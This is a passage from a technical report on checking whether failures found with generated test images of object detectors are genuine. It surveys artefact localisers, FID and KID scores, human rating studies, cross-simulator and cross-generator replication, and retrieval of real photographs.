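Skipping the repair and discarding every failing image that a localiser marks could remove the failures that a safety tester most wants to find. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran their model on real photographs, it left most of them unmarked, but it wrongly marked features such as a tattooed arm, a watermark, blurry corners of bedrooms and tennis rackets with motion blur.

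The pattern makes sense, because a localiser learns what looks wrong in mostly ordinary pictures. Motion blur, smeared raindrops on a lens and a sofa in the road all look wrong, but they are also potential triggering conditions. A filter based on the localiser would be most likely to delete failures with unusual causes, which would make the detector look safer in rare conditions than it is.

A filter does more harm the more often it flags genuine failures. *SalArt-VQA* measured how often vision-language models report an artefact in faulty images and in ordinary real photographs. The table applies those rates to the earlier example of 149 failures (100 spurious and 49 genuine) and assumes that the tester discards every failure the model flags.

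| Model | Flags faulty images | Flags real photographs | Failures left, spurious / genuine | Spurious share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 100 / 49 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% | 1 / 25 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% | 17 / 46 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% | 52 / 49 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% | 95 / 49 | 66% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves the cleanest list of failures but removes half of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite seems to offer the best compromise. However, the benchmark used obvious artefacts in simple pictures, along with ordinary photographs. If Flash Lite flagged half of the genuine failures because they involved blur or strange objects, about 25 genuine failures and 17 spurious ones would remain.

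Training on real photographs can reduce false alarms. Wang and colleagues added photographs of people with no artefacts marked, so that their models would learn what normal bodies look like. Kam and colleagues did the same with real videos, which made up a quarter of their training samples. Their localiser still marked a region in 12% of real videos without artefacts. For road testing, the added photographs would need to include the rare conditions, such as glare, spray and overloaded vehicles.

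Before using a localiser, a tester can run it on real photographs to measure how often it marks artefacts that aren't there. If it marks artefacts in 40 of 100 real photographs that contain motion blur, a mark on a blurred car in a generated image is poor evidence of an artefact. Using the marks to decide which failures to examine first is also safer than deleting anything automatically.

### Scores for images and sets of images

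A localiser can also produce a score for a whole image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues divided the marked area by the area of the image, so a higher score means more artefacts. They showed people about 100 pairs of images from each of two generators and asked which was better. People preferred the image with the lower score in 74% of the StyleGAN2 pairs and 64% of the Stable Diffusion pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The score is less suitable for detector testing because a badly garbled pedestrian who fills 0.5% of the image can add at most 0.5 percentage points to it. Calculating the marked share inside the missed object's reference box would avoid this.

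Two other common scores, FID and KID, describe sets of images. SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with one particular original, but FID and KID compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Both first pass every image through a trained classifier and take a list of numbers, called features, from one of its last layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real and generated features:

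$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the features in pairs. With $x$ and $x'$ from two real images, $y$ and $y'$ from two generated ones, and $d$ as the number of features per image, it is

$$\mathrm{KID}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],\qquad k(u,v)=\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{d}+1\right)^3$$

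Lower scores are better for both FID and KID. FID tends to be too high when the image sets are small, but the usual estimate of KID doesn't have this bias.

In the HyNeA experiments on ImageNet, Weissl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between FID and human realism ratings. This supports using FID to compare generators or settings. FID does not help to sort individual failures, because it gives only one score for a whole set of images.

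A good score for the set doesn't show that artefacts are too rare to matter, either. If a share $a$ of the generated images has artefacts and the features of the rest are distributed like those of the real photographs, KID equals $a^2$ times its value for a set of only faulty images, and the first term of FID shrinks by the same factor. With artefacts in 2% of the images, that factor is 1/2,500, so the score would barely change, even though that 2% caused two-thirds of the detector's failures in the earlier example.

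Calculating the score only for the failing images would make artefacts more visible, but it would also penalise rare scenes. A set of perfectly rendered snowstorms has a high FID when the comparison photographs show dry roads. To avoid this, the comparison set would have to contain real snowstorms, but the tester lacks photographs of rare conditions.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) examined KID as a filter for test images. They altered ordinary images with combinations of changes such as blur, brightness and zoom, calculated the KID of each combination, and proposed that testers exclude combinations above a threshold. In one dataset, images with values up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. In another, people could identify some images but not others with the same KID, and some images with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower one. The study used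 altered images for testing classifiers, not generated road scenes, but KID is calculated the same way for both. Arif and colleagues conclude that a suitable threshold depends on the data, the type of change and the application, and that choosing one takes expert judgement.

Scores for whole videos have also misled researchers about repairs. Kam and colleagues had a vision-language model rate how severe the artefacts were before and after each repair. Two methods that regenerated the whole video scored better than the team's own local repair. But when people watched ten of the clips, they gave those two methods 2.1 and 2.4 out of 5 for removing the artefact, compared with 3.6 for the local repair. The regenerated videos looked clean but no longer showed the same scene, so a detector that succeeds on one has not been tested on the original scene.

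## People sorting valid from invalid test images

People can also judge test images without a localiser or an automatic score. Several research teams have surveyed people about images that fooled a classifier, mainly to check whether the images still showed what they were supposed to. People judge this fairly well. The teams did not ask them to identify what made the model fail, which is harder.

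### Validity and label preservation

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five programs that create images to fool classifiers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of an existing image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter numbers inside an image generator, and DeepJanus converts a digit to line art and bends the lines. The classifiers recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographed house numbers (SVHN) or everyday objects (ImageNet). For each digit task, each program made 100 misclassified images that were supposed to show a 5. For ImageNet, every program except DeepJanus made 20 that were supposed to show a pizza.

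The team recruited 220 people online and showed each image to two of them. For the digit tasks, participants picked the digit they saw or answered that there was none. For ImageNet, they chose one of four answers: pizza, the class the classifier had predicted, another real object, or no real object. An image counted as valid if both people recognised something that belonged to the task, and invalid if neither did. The table shows averages across the programs.

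| Task | Both people agreed on validity | Valid, of those agreed | Label kept, of the valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| House numbers | 73% | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet (pizza) | 88% | 88% | 93% |

A valid image can still have the wrong label. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Most of the others had turned into a different digit, so the classifier may have been right about them.

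Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two people disagreed. Both people judged 296 of the 500 house-number images valid, which is 59% of all the images but 81% of those they agreed on. The dropped images are probably the most ambiguous, so the 81% figure somewhat overstates the share of valid images.

The study's best-known result, that 84% of the images were valid, comes from two automated validators and not from people. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier, and they reject any image that the VAE rebuilds badly. Their verdicts matched people's in 78% of cases on average, but they were sometimes much too strict or too lenient:

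- DeepJanus drew its house numbers in black and white. One validator accepted 1 of the 100 images and the other accepted none, whereas people judged 61% valid.
- DeepXplore often changed the black background of the handwritten digits. People judged 75 of its images valid, and the validators rejected 65 and 60 of those.
- Both validators accepted every ImageNet image, including six that people had agreed were invalid.

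The validators still had an average accuracy of 87% on ImageNet because most of the images were valid. Riccio and Tonella think that ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost any picture from small features. Road photographs are varied too, so such a validator would probably accept a garbled car.

### Recognisable images that contain the cause of the failure

Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They point out that a valid image need not be realistic, since an altered picture of a dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog. Their survey could therefore reveal label errors but not artefacts.

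People judged at least 96% of DLFuzz's images valid on every task, the best result of the five programs. But DLFuzz adds faint noise that makes the classifier more likely to fail. Riccio and Tonella say that such programs mainly produce adversarial images, which are more relevant to security testing than to ordinary testing. The images people most often judged valid were therefore among the least likely to represent a triggering condition.

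The same can happen with a detector that relies on fine texture, because a person can still recognise a car by its overall shape and setting despite garbled paint or an eight-pixel grid.

### A comparison of three types of generator

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, which Riccio and three colleagues presented in 2025, compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models using a similar survey of 364 assessors, again with two per image. GIFTbench, a population search, altered each latent until the classifier failed. The table shows how many of the failing images both assessors judged valid and still correctly labelled, at the larger of two noise settings.

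| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced the most usable failures for animals, vehicles and objects but the fewest for digits. Over all five tasks, 38% of its failures were usable, compared with 30% for each of the other two models. The share ranged from 4% to 86% across tasks, so these figures can't replace a survey of road images.

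More noise did not consistently make the images less valid. With the diffusion model, the share of valid house-number images fell from 39% to 23% at the larger noise setting, but the share stayed above 90% for teddy bears and pizzas.

On those two ImageNet classes, 68% of the diffusion model's failures were usable. This is well above GIFTbench's label-preservation score in the HyNeA study, but that study used different classifiers and only four GIFTbench images.

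### Labelling only the doubtful images

Checking every image by hand takes a lot of time. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, built a tool called HiL-TV that uses active learning, which means that it asks people only about images it is unsure of:

1. People label a small share of the images, such as 10%, as valid or invalid.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict these labels from 13 scores that compare each edited image with its original, including SSIM.
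3. The classifier labels the remaining images, and the tool keeps the labels that are confident enough.
4. People label a random batch of the images that are left, and the classifier learns from those as well. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until every image has a label.

The team tried it on two sets of images. For the first, a company had used InstructPix2Pix to add rain, fog and snow to photographs of South Korean power-line equipment, and only 54% of the edited images were valid. The second was a public set of small photographs with simpler changes, such as altered brightness and added frost.

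| Images | Labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Errors among the automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power equipment | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% |
| Small photographs | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% |
| Small photographs | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% |

HiL-TV saved about 80% of the labelling on the power equipment at 96% accuracy, but only about half on the small photographs. The last column is higher than the overall error rate because the overall rate counts the human labels as correct. These results are the best from 720 configurations per dataset and used stored labels instead of live raters, so the tool would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

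In a separate comparison, an average of 96.7% of the images HiL-TV accepted were valid. At the failure rates assumed earlier (30% on invalid images and 2% on valid ones), the 3.3% that were invalid would cause about a third of all failures, so someone still has to inspect the failing images.

### How far raters agree

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading, because people who nearly always answer "valid" will agree often by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when there are several raters. Suppose $n$ people rate each of $N$ images, and $n_{ij}$ of them put image $i$ in category $j$. The share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the images, is

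$$\bar P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If $p_j$ is the share of all answers in category $j$, chance agreement is $P_e=\sum_j p_j^2$, and

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

For example, three people rate ten images. All three call six images valid and one invalid, and they split two to one in favour of valid on the other three. Pairwise agreement is 1 on seven images and 1/3 on three, so the mean agreement is $\bar P=0.8$. Since 80% of the answers are "valid", the agreement expected by chance is $P_e=0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, and kappa is 0.375. When answers are spread more evenly, lower raw agreement can give a similar kappa. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of cultural values in generated images, annotators agreed 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30.

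In the HyNeA study, Weissl and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336 ± 0.053, which they describe as fair agreement. The figure is based on 11 valid responses to one batch of images and 9 to the other, so a few careless raters could have lowered it noticeably. Raters were seldom unsure whether the object was present (2.5% of cases for HyNeA and 7.5% for the other methods), so doubt about the object explains little of the disagreement.

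Training may help. Ghobari and colleagues gave two raters written criteria and about three hours of training, and the raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. The comparison is only suggestive, because Cohen's kappa is the version for two raters and the images were different. Even these raters could not tell whether an edit had preserved a defect such as a cracked insulator. Company experts had to recheck every image the raters had passed.

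### A triage protocol for detector failures

None of these surveys asked people to sort detector failures by cause. A tester could do so by combining their methods with some from tests of other models:

1. Mix the failing images with generated images on which the detector succeeded and with real photographs. Raters who see only failures may find a fault in every image, and the tester can't tell how often they would find one anyway. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang and colleagues used real photographs and generated images without the target artefact as controls.
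2. Outline one object in every image, and hide the detector's boxes and scores. Raters who know that the detector failed may look for an excuse for it. *VLTest* (2026), a method for testing vision-language models, has an automated judge that decides whether the expected answer still holds before it sees the tested model's output. The outline is an addition for detector testing.
3. Ask what the object is and whether the reference box fits it. This catches label errors. Riccio and Tonella asked about the class, but a box question is also necessary for a detector.
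4. Ask separately how realistic the object looks, so that raters do not reject a correct label because the picture is odd. Weissl and colleagues asked about realism and the object's presence separately.
5. Ask what, if anything, would make the object hard to detect, and have the rater mark the place. This prevents a verdict based on a general impression. No published study appears to have asked people this about detector failures.
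6. Allow "undecided" as an answer to every question, so that guesses don't end up as findings. Weissl and colleagues offered "unsure", and the judge in *VLTest* can abstain. If two raters disagree, a third can decide, but the tester should keep unresolved images as undecided instead of dropping them.

A false detection has no real object to outline, so the tester can instead outline the area of the false box, and a similar patch of background in the other images.

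| Raters' answers | Result of triage |
|---|---|
| The object is missing or the reference box does not fit | Spurious, because of a label error |
| The label is right and an artefact affects the object | Probably spurious if such artefacts are much rarer in the controls, otherwise undecided |
| The label is right and a real condition, such as glare, hides the object | Possibly genuine |
| The raters name no cause or cannot agree | Undecided |

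The controls also give an estimate of how many failures the artefacts caused. Suppose raters mark an artefact on the object in 60 of 100 failing images and in 20 of 100 generated images on which the detector succeeded. The unmarked images then include 40 failures and 80 successes, or one failure for every two successes. If artefacts were harmless, the marked images would have the same ratio, so their 20 successes would come with about 10 failures. There are 60, so artefacts may have caused about 50 of the 100 failures. This estimate assumes that failures are rare and that artefacts aren't more common in difficult scenes.

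Raters can only suggest a cause for an individual failure. The filtering and repair tests described earlier can then check the suggestion.

### What raters miss and what they wrongly reject

People can't see faint frequency patterns, and adding more raters doesn't help because they all miss the same thing. If each rater independently misjudges 10% of images, a majority of three misjudges only 2.8%. But if the artefact is invisible, the majority is wrong every time. A detector failure on an image with no visible fault should therefore stay undecided until a filtering test has ruled out a hidden pattern.

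Raters also mistake real pictures for fakes. People recognised only 67% of real photographs as real in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) and about 80% in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025). If raters wrongly rejected a fifth of the 49 genuine failures in the earlier example, the tester would lose about ten. As with localisers, the loss could be larger for rare conditions, so the real photographs among the controls should include some that show those conditions.

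Asking whether a person can see the object can also lead testers to discard valid images. Ghobari and colleagues treated an image as invalid if the snow was so thick that even an expert could not inspect the equipment. This may be sensible for an inspection program, but a pedestrian whom people can't see in a white-out is still on the road. The tester should keep such an image if the scene description places a pedestrian there and the snow is plausible.

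The cost is modest for small sets. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for a survey of 23 questions, or roughly 9 cents per image. With 149 failures, the same number of each kind of control and three raters per image, the total would be about $120. The protocol includes more questions, which would raise the cost, as would expert raters. If a search produces thousands of failures, it would make sense to triage a random sample first.

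### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model costs less than a person, but the evidence so far supports using one to check labels more than to judge artefacts. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), automatic pass-or-fail answers about the content of generated images matched the human majority on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that required visual evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when it had to ground its answer in the image. A tester who uses a model should therefore have the model point to the object before judging it.

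Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found that, when judging whether an image fitted its prompt, a vision-language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It agreed with them less well about artefacts, and was too lenient about faults such as glitches at boundaries. Xiao and colleagues found that general-purpose models, including the 2024 model GPT-4o, did no better than guessing on most types of artefact, the exception being garbled symbols.

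*SalArt-VQA* shows that a model can flag an artefact for the wrong reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed nearly all the obvious artefacts but located and described them correctly in only 53% of the images. The three human raters answered all the questions about these images correctly. Newer models may do better, but a tester using one for the question about cause should check the places it marks as well as its yes-or-no answers.

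Agreement among several models is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, three models agreed with each other 74% of the time (kappa 0.55), but their majority verdict matched people's with a kappa of only 0.15. The task was to compare how strongly two images expressed a value, which is more subjective than spotting a broken wheel. Still, models with the same weakness could all miss the same artefact, so the tester should compare their verdicts with human ones on some of the failing images.

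## Repeating a failure in another simulator, generator or photograph

Judges of a single image can all miss the same artefact, so a tester can also check a failure by recreating the scene another way. If a second generator draws a cyclist on wet cobblestones and the detector misses that cyclist too, garbled cobblestones in the first image are less likely to have caused the failure. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from lane-keeping systems tested in ordinary driving simulators, which use 3D graphics rather than image generators.

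### Searching in two simulators at once

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, introduced MultiSim, a population search that tests every candidate road in two simulators. The program describes a road by the angles and lengths of its segments and measures how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the largest distances in the two simulators, the search looks for roads $r$ that do well on four objectives:

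$$\max_r\;\bigl(e_1(r),\;\; e_2(r),\;\; -|e_1(r)-e_2(r)|,\;\; d(r,A)\bigr)$$

The first two objectives favour roads that cause trouble, and the third favours roads on which the simulators agree. Agreement alone would not be enough, since the simulators also agree on easy roads where nothing goes wrong. The last objective favours variety, because $d(r,A)$ is the distance between the road and an archive $A$ of earlier ones. The program ranks one road above another if the first is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest, rather than adding the objectives together. A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

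The team checked the failures in a simulator that the search had not used. They grouped the failing roads by number of turns and sharpness of bends, picked three roads at random from each group and drove each one five times. They counted a failure as confirmed only if it happened all five times. The experiment covered three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) and three lane-keeping systems, each trained on images from all three simulators.

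For comparison, the team ran a single-simulator search and an earlier method called digital siblings, described in *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023). That method searches in two simulators separately, reruns each road in the other simulator and keeps the failures that occur in both.

| Method | The system had already failed in | It then had to fail in | Share confirmed |
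|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSim | Two simulators, searched together | The third | 70% |
| Digital siblings | Two simulators, searched separately | The third | 65% |
| Single-simulator search | One simulator | Both of the others | 47% |

In every row, a confirmed failure is one where the system failed in all three simulators. But MultiSim and digital siblings had already discarded the failures on which two simulators disagreed, which tends to raise the share of failures that are confirmed, however good the search is. It is fairer to compare those two methods with each other, and the gain is then only five percentage points. MultiSim also found more confirmed failures than digital siblings, up to 3.4 times as many on average. For one lane-keeping system, however, a search in Udacity alone found about as many confirmed failures as the best version of MultiSim, along with many that the other simulators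 did not confirm.

Sorokin and colleagues call a failure "valid" if the simulators agree on it. No real car drove these roads, so the 70% does not mean that 70% of the failures would happen on a real road.

Results for individual systems also varied widely around the average. When MultiSim searched for failures in BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of those it found for DAVE-2, a convolutional steering network, recurred in Udacity. For TCP, a system that combines the camera image with a planned path, only 25% did. So agreement between two simulators was sometimes a poor predictor of failure in a third.

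Even the 99% may be less impressive than it looks, because failures may be too easy to confirm in Udacity. The team noticed that Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the other two, and such a car will leave many difficult roads whatever the lane-keeping system does.

Some disagreements looked like simulator faults. In BeamNG, but not in the other simulators, the car often moved into the left lane just before the end of the road, perhaps because of how BeamNG draws the place where the road stops. Other disagreements were probably borderline cases. The team trained a classifier to predict disagreements from the shape of the road, and it predicted them mostly for shapes between those that caused failures and those that didn't. A small difference in physics could decide the outcome on such roads, and a real car might fail on them too.

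### Agreement compared with a digital twin

Biagiola and colleagues came closer to testing whether agreement predicts failures of a real vehicle. They ran lane-keeping systems in BeamNG and Udacity and compared the results with those from a digital twin, a simulator that replicates one particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16-scale electric car. In an earlier study, steering angles in the twin were statistically indistinguishable from those of the physical car, but the physical car did not drive the roads in this experiment.

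The team grouped similar roads and calculated the share that failed in each simulator. They then multiplied the two shares:

$$p_{\text{combined}} = p_{\text{BeamNG}} \times p_{\text{Udacity}}$$

If all the roads in a group fail in Udacity but none fail in BeamNG, the product is 0%. The measure is deliberately conservative. If half the roads fail in each simulator, the product is only 25%, even if the same roads fail in both.

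The table shows how closely each prediction correlated with the failure rates in the twin. Half the tests used the simulators' own images, and the other half used images that a CycleGAN had made to look like photographs.

| System | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulator | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur | Simulator | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | Simulator | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
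| DAVE-2 | CycleGAN | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | CycleGAN | 0.417 | 0.34 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | CycleGAN | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination beat both simulators in four of the six cases, but by 0.01 or less in two of those. It mainly protects testers from relying on the worse simulator, which they usually can't identify in advance.

All the correlations for DAVE-2 and Chauffeur were much lower with images from the CycleGAN. The CycleGAN may have added errors of its own. But the systems also drove better on those images, completing 95% of a set of test roads in the twin instead of 69%, and rarer failures are harder to predict.

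Combining the simulators helped partly because their errors offset each other. With the CycleGAN's images, DAVE-2 made smaller steering errors in BeamNG than in the twin, and larger ones in Udacity. Two image generators, however, may well err in the same direction.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes searches for dangerous situations for a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Both searches exposed weaknesses, but according to Sorokin and colleagues, the safety violations differed between the simulators. The 2020 paper recommends testing in more than one simulator.

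### From simulators to image generators

In a cross-generator check, a tester renders the same scene description with a second image generator. The description should specify everything that could make the scene genuinely difficult: the type of object, its position, size and pose, the camera angle, the weather and the direction of the light. A text prompt leaves much of this open, so the tester should also supply a layout map if the generator accepts one.

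The generators themselves should have as little as possible in common.

| Common to both generators | Artefact that could recur |
|---|---|
| Image decoder | The same periodic pattern and loss of fine detail |
| Training photographs | The same compression grid or unrealistic lighting |
| Layout map traced from the first generated image | The same wrong outline |
| Ambiguous prompt | The same wrong object |

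Many artefacts differ between generators. According to *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025), classifiers that recognise AI-made images by specific artefacts tend to do poorly on generators they were not trained on. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) reports that the traces diffusion models leave are often specific to one model, more so than those of GANs.

However, two unrelated diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs may both reproduce the compression grid described earlier. Lighting faults can be even more widespread. The 16 image models that Giroux and colleagues tested share a bias towards frontal lighting, so switching from one to another might not remove it.

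Repeating a failure in a second version of Stable Diffusion, or in a copy of the same generator tuned on road scenes, would therefore be a weak check on whether the generator caused it. An ordinary 3D renderer is a better second source because it has no learned decoder or training data. It has its own faults, but they are less likely to match the generator's.

The tester also needs control images from the second generator. In *AUTHENTICATION*, a detector classified a car as a truck when a piece of road was visible behind its roof. To check whether this failure recurs, a tester could use another generator to make 20 images of the car with road behind the roof and 20 with sky there. If the detector reports a truck in 12 of the road images and 1 of the sky images, the failure has recurred. If the counts are 12 and 11, the detector probably has trouble with the second generator's cars in general.

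### A published check with classifiers

No published study appears to have tested individual failures of an object detector this way. The closest example is a study of image classifiers, in which Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used the image generator Imagen to look for failures:

1. Imagen drew many pictures of an object from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
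2. A second model wrote captions for the pictures that a classifier got wrong.
3. Imagen drew new pictures from those captions, and the team checked whether the classifier failed more often on them.
4. The program shortened the caption to the part that mattered, for instance "it is on a flower".

A caption describes the scene in an image and usually leaves out the image's artefacts, so new images generated from the caption should not reproduce an accidental flaw. They can still contain a flaw that Imagen produces whenever it generates that kind of scene.

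The classifier mistook 0.0014% of flies for bees, but 0.72% when the flies were on flowers. It almost never mistook a crayfish for a chain-link fence, but did so for 1.73% of crayfish in nets. The team repeated both tests with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, using 30 images per prompt, to rule out artefacts specific to Imagen.

With DALL-E 2, the number of flies mistaken for bees rose from 0 to 9 when the fly was on a flower, and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from 0 to 4 when the crayfish was in a net. With Stable Diffusion, the number of failures rose from 1 to 2 for flies and from 4 to 16 for crayfish. The fly increase with DALL-E 2 and the crayfish increase with Stable Diffusion are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two could be, so each failure clearly recurred with only one of these two other generators.

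The plain prompts were needed as controls. The classifier failed on 12 of DALL-E 2's 30 flies even without a flower, although it had failed on fewer than 1% of Imagen's. Attributing every error on images of flies on flowers to the flower would have made its effect look much larger than it was.

Wiles and colleagues also measured how often Imagen drew the wrong thing. Of 2,000 images, ten for each of 200 classes, 3.95% did not show the requested object. In 1.45%, the object came from a different family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina, a wind instrument. Porcupines were the only class that Imagen got wrong systematically.

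These rates are low, but with the plain prompts the classifier failed on only 0.11% to 0.93% of the images of the three main classes. If 1.45% of those images had shown an object from the wrong family, label errors could have explained every failure. The errors were probably concentrated in other classes, but an average over 200 classes is not enough to confirm that.

A second generator will not always reveal the first one's errors. Wiles and colleagues point out that "walking stick" can mean a cane or an insect, and two generators could easily depict the same wrong one.

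### How much a repeated failure proves

The value of a repeated failure depends on how often spurious failures recur. Let $p$ be the probability that a failure is genuine before the check, $r_g$ the share of genuine failures that recur and $r_s$ the share of spurious ones that do. If the failure recurs, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{recurs})=\frac{p\,r_g}{p\,r_g+(1-p)\,r_s}$$

Suppose a failure is equally likely to be genuine or spurious, and genuine failures recur in a second generator 80% of the time. If spurious failures recur only 2% of the time, the probability that a repeated failure is genuine is 0.80/0.82, or 98%. If the two generators share many artefacts and spurious failures recur 40% of the time, the probability falls to 0.80/1.20, or 67%.

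The starting probability matters as well. The second row of the table uses the earlier example, in which 49 of 149 failures were genuine. The last row represents a search that has drifted towards artefacts until only 1% of its failures are genuine.

| Genuine before the check | Genuine after a repeat, if 2% of spurious failures recur | Genuine after a repeat, if 40% recur |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 67% |
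| 33% | 95% | 49% |
| 1% | 29% | 2% |

Nobody has measured these recurrence rates for detectors, so the percentages are only illustrations. They suggest that a tester should remove the obvious artefacts before using a second generator, because the check works poorly when almost all the listed failures are spurious.

Adding more images from the same second generator does not remove shared artefacts, because repetition removes only the faults that vary from image to image. Taking the median over nine random seeds has the same limitation.

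### Genuine failures that do not recur

A failure that does not recur can still be genuine. If half of all failures are genuine, and 80% of genuine failures and 2% of spurious ones recur, then 17% of the failures that do not recur are genuine. In the example of 149 failures, a tester who discarded every failure that did not recur would lose about 10 of the 49 genuine ones.

The loss is greater if the second generator can't draw the condition. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that diffusion models often misrepresent rare concepts and that the result depends strongly on the random seed. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a lawnmower falling from the sky. ImageNet contains a real photograph of this, but a generator asked for a lawnmower might almost never produce such an image.

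Suppose the second generator draws the right condition only 30% of the time and the detector has no trouble with the other images. Genuine failures then recur 24% of the time instead of 80%, and 44% of the failures that do not recur are genuine. That is barely below the 50% the tester started with, so the lack of recurrence is almost no evidence that a failure is spurious.

To avoid this, the tester should look at each new image before running the detector and exclude those that do not show the condition. If hardly any images remain, the failure is undecided. This will happen most often with rare conditions.

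A description of a picture can leave out what caused the classifier to fail. In one Imagen picture, the classifier mistook a crayfish for a chain-link fence. The reason was obvious to people, but the automatic caption mentioned only the animal's colour, antennae and position. New pictures generated from that caption would not have tested the real cause.

### Looking for real photographs

Real photographs contain no generator artefacts. Wiles and colleagues searched Google Images for their two main failures and collected 30 photographs per query. The number of flies mistaken for bees rose from 0 to 2 when the fly was on a flower, and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from 0 to 4 when the crayfish was in a net. The errors can therefore happen on real images, but there are too few photographs to show reliably that the flower or net makes them more common.

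The team then tried 36 other failures with up to 100 photographs per query and five classifiers. The table shows some of the results.

| Object and condition | Mistaken for | Generated images | Photographs with the condition | Photographs from the plain query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying | Hummingbird | 7.4% | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| Lighthouse on a small island | Submarine | 12.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
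| Lighter with a flame | Candle | 41.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| White, fluffy feather boa | Maltese dog | 41.7% | 0% | 0% |
| White envelope with a red dot | Ping-pong ball | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Only 6 of the 36 failures occurred in photographs. The team suggests that the other searches returned too few images to reveal the rest. This is plausible for the many failures that affected about 1% of generated images, since a set of 100 photographs would show no failure about a third of the time. But too few photographs can't explain the result for the feather boa, because if the true rate were 42%, about 42 of 100 photographs should have failed.

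One possible reason is that some photographs did not match the description, because the program downloaded them automatically. Another is that the five classifiers differed from the one that failed on the generated images. If neither is true, Imagen's feather boas must have looked more like dogs than real ones do, which would make the failure largely spurious. Removing the mismatched photographs and running the original classifier on the rest would distinguish these explanations.

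Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, took the search for photographs much further. They tested vision-language models that report seeing an object when it isn't there. Their program adjusts the input to a diffusion model to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log(1-p_{\text{obj}})$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that the tested model answers "yes" when asked whether the object is visible, and $p_{\text{obj}}$ is a separate recognition model's confidence that it is visible. The second term prevents the program from simply drawing the object.

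The program then uses the generated image only as a search query. It finds 20 similar pictures in a collection of billions from the web, removes any in which the recognition model detects the object, and runs the tested model on the rest. For each picture the tested model gets wrong, the program searches for 50 more like it. An artefact in the generated image can skew the search, but it cannot cause the errors on the retrieved pictures.

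For the model PaliGemma, this produced about 222,000 failing pictures, compared with 99,000 when the program used written descriptions as queries. Some results were surprising, such as the model reporting a leopard in pictures of beads. The team checked 3,800 pictures by hand and found that 5.2% did contain the object the model reported, 7.8% were ambiguous, and about 87% were clear errors.

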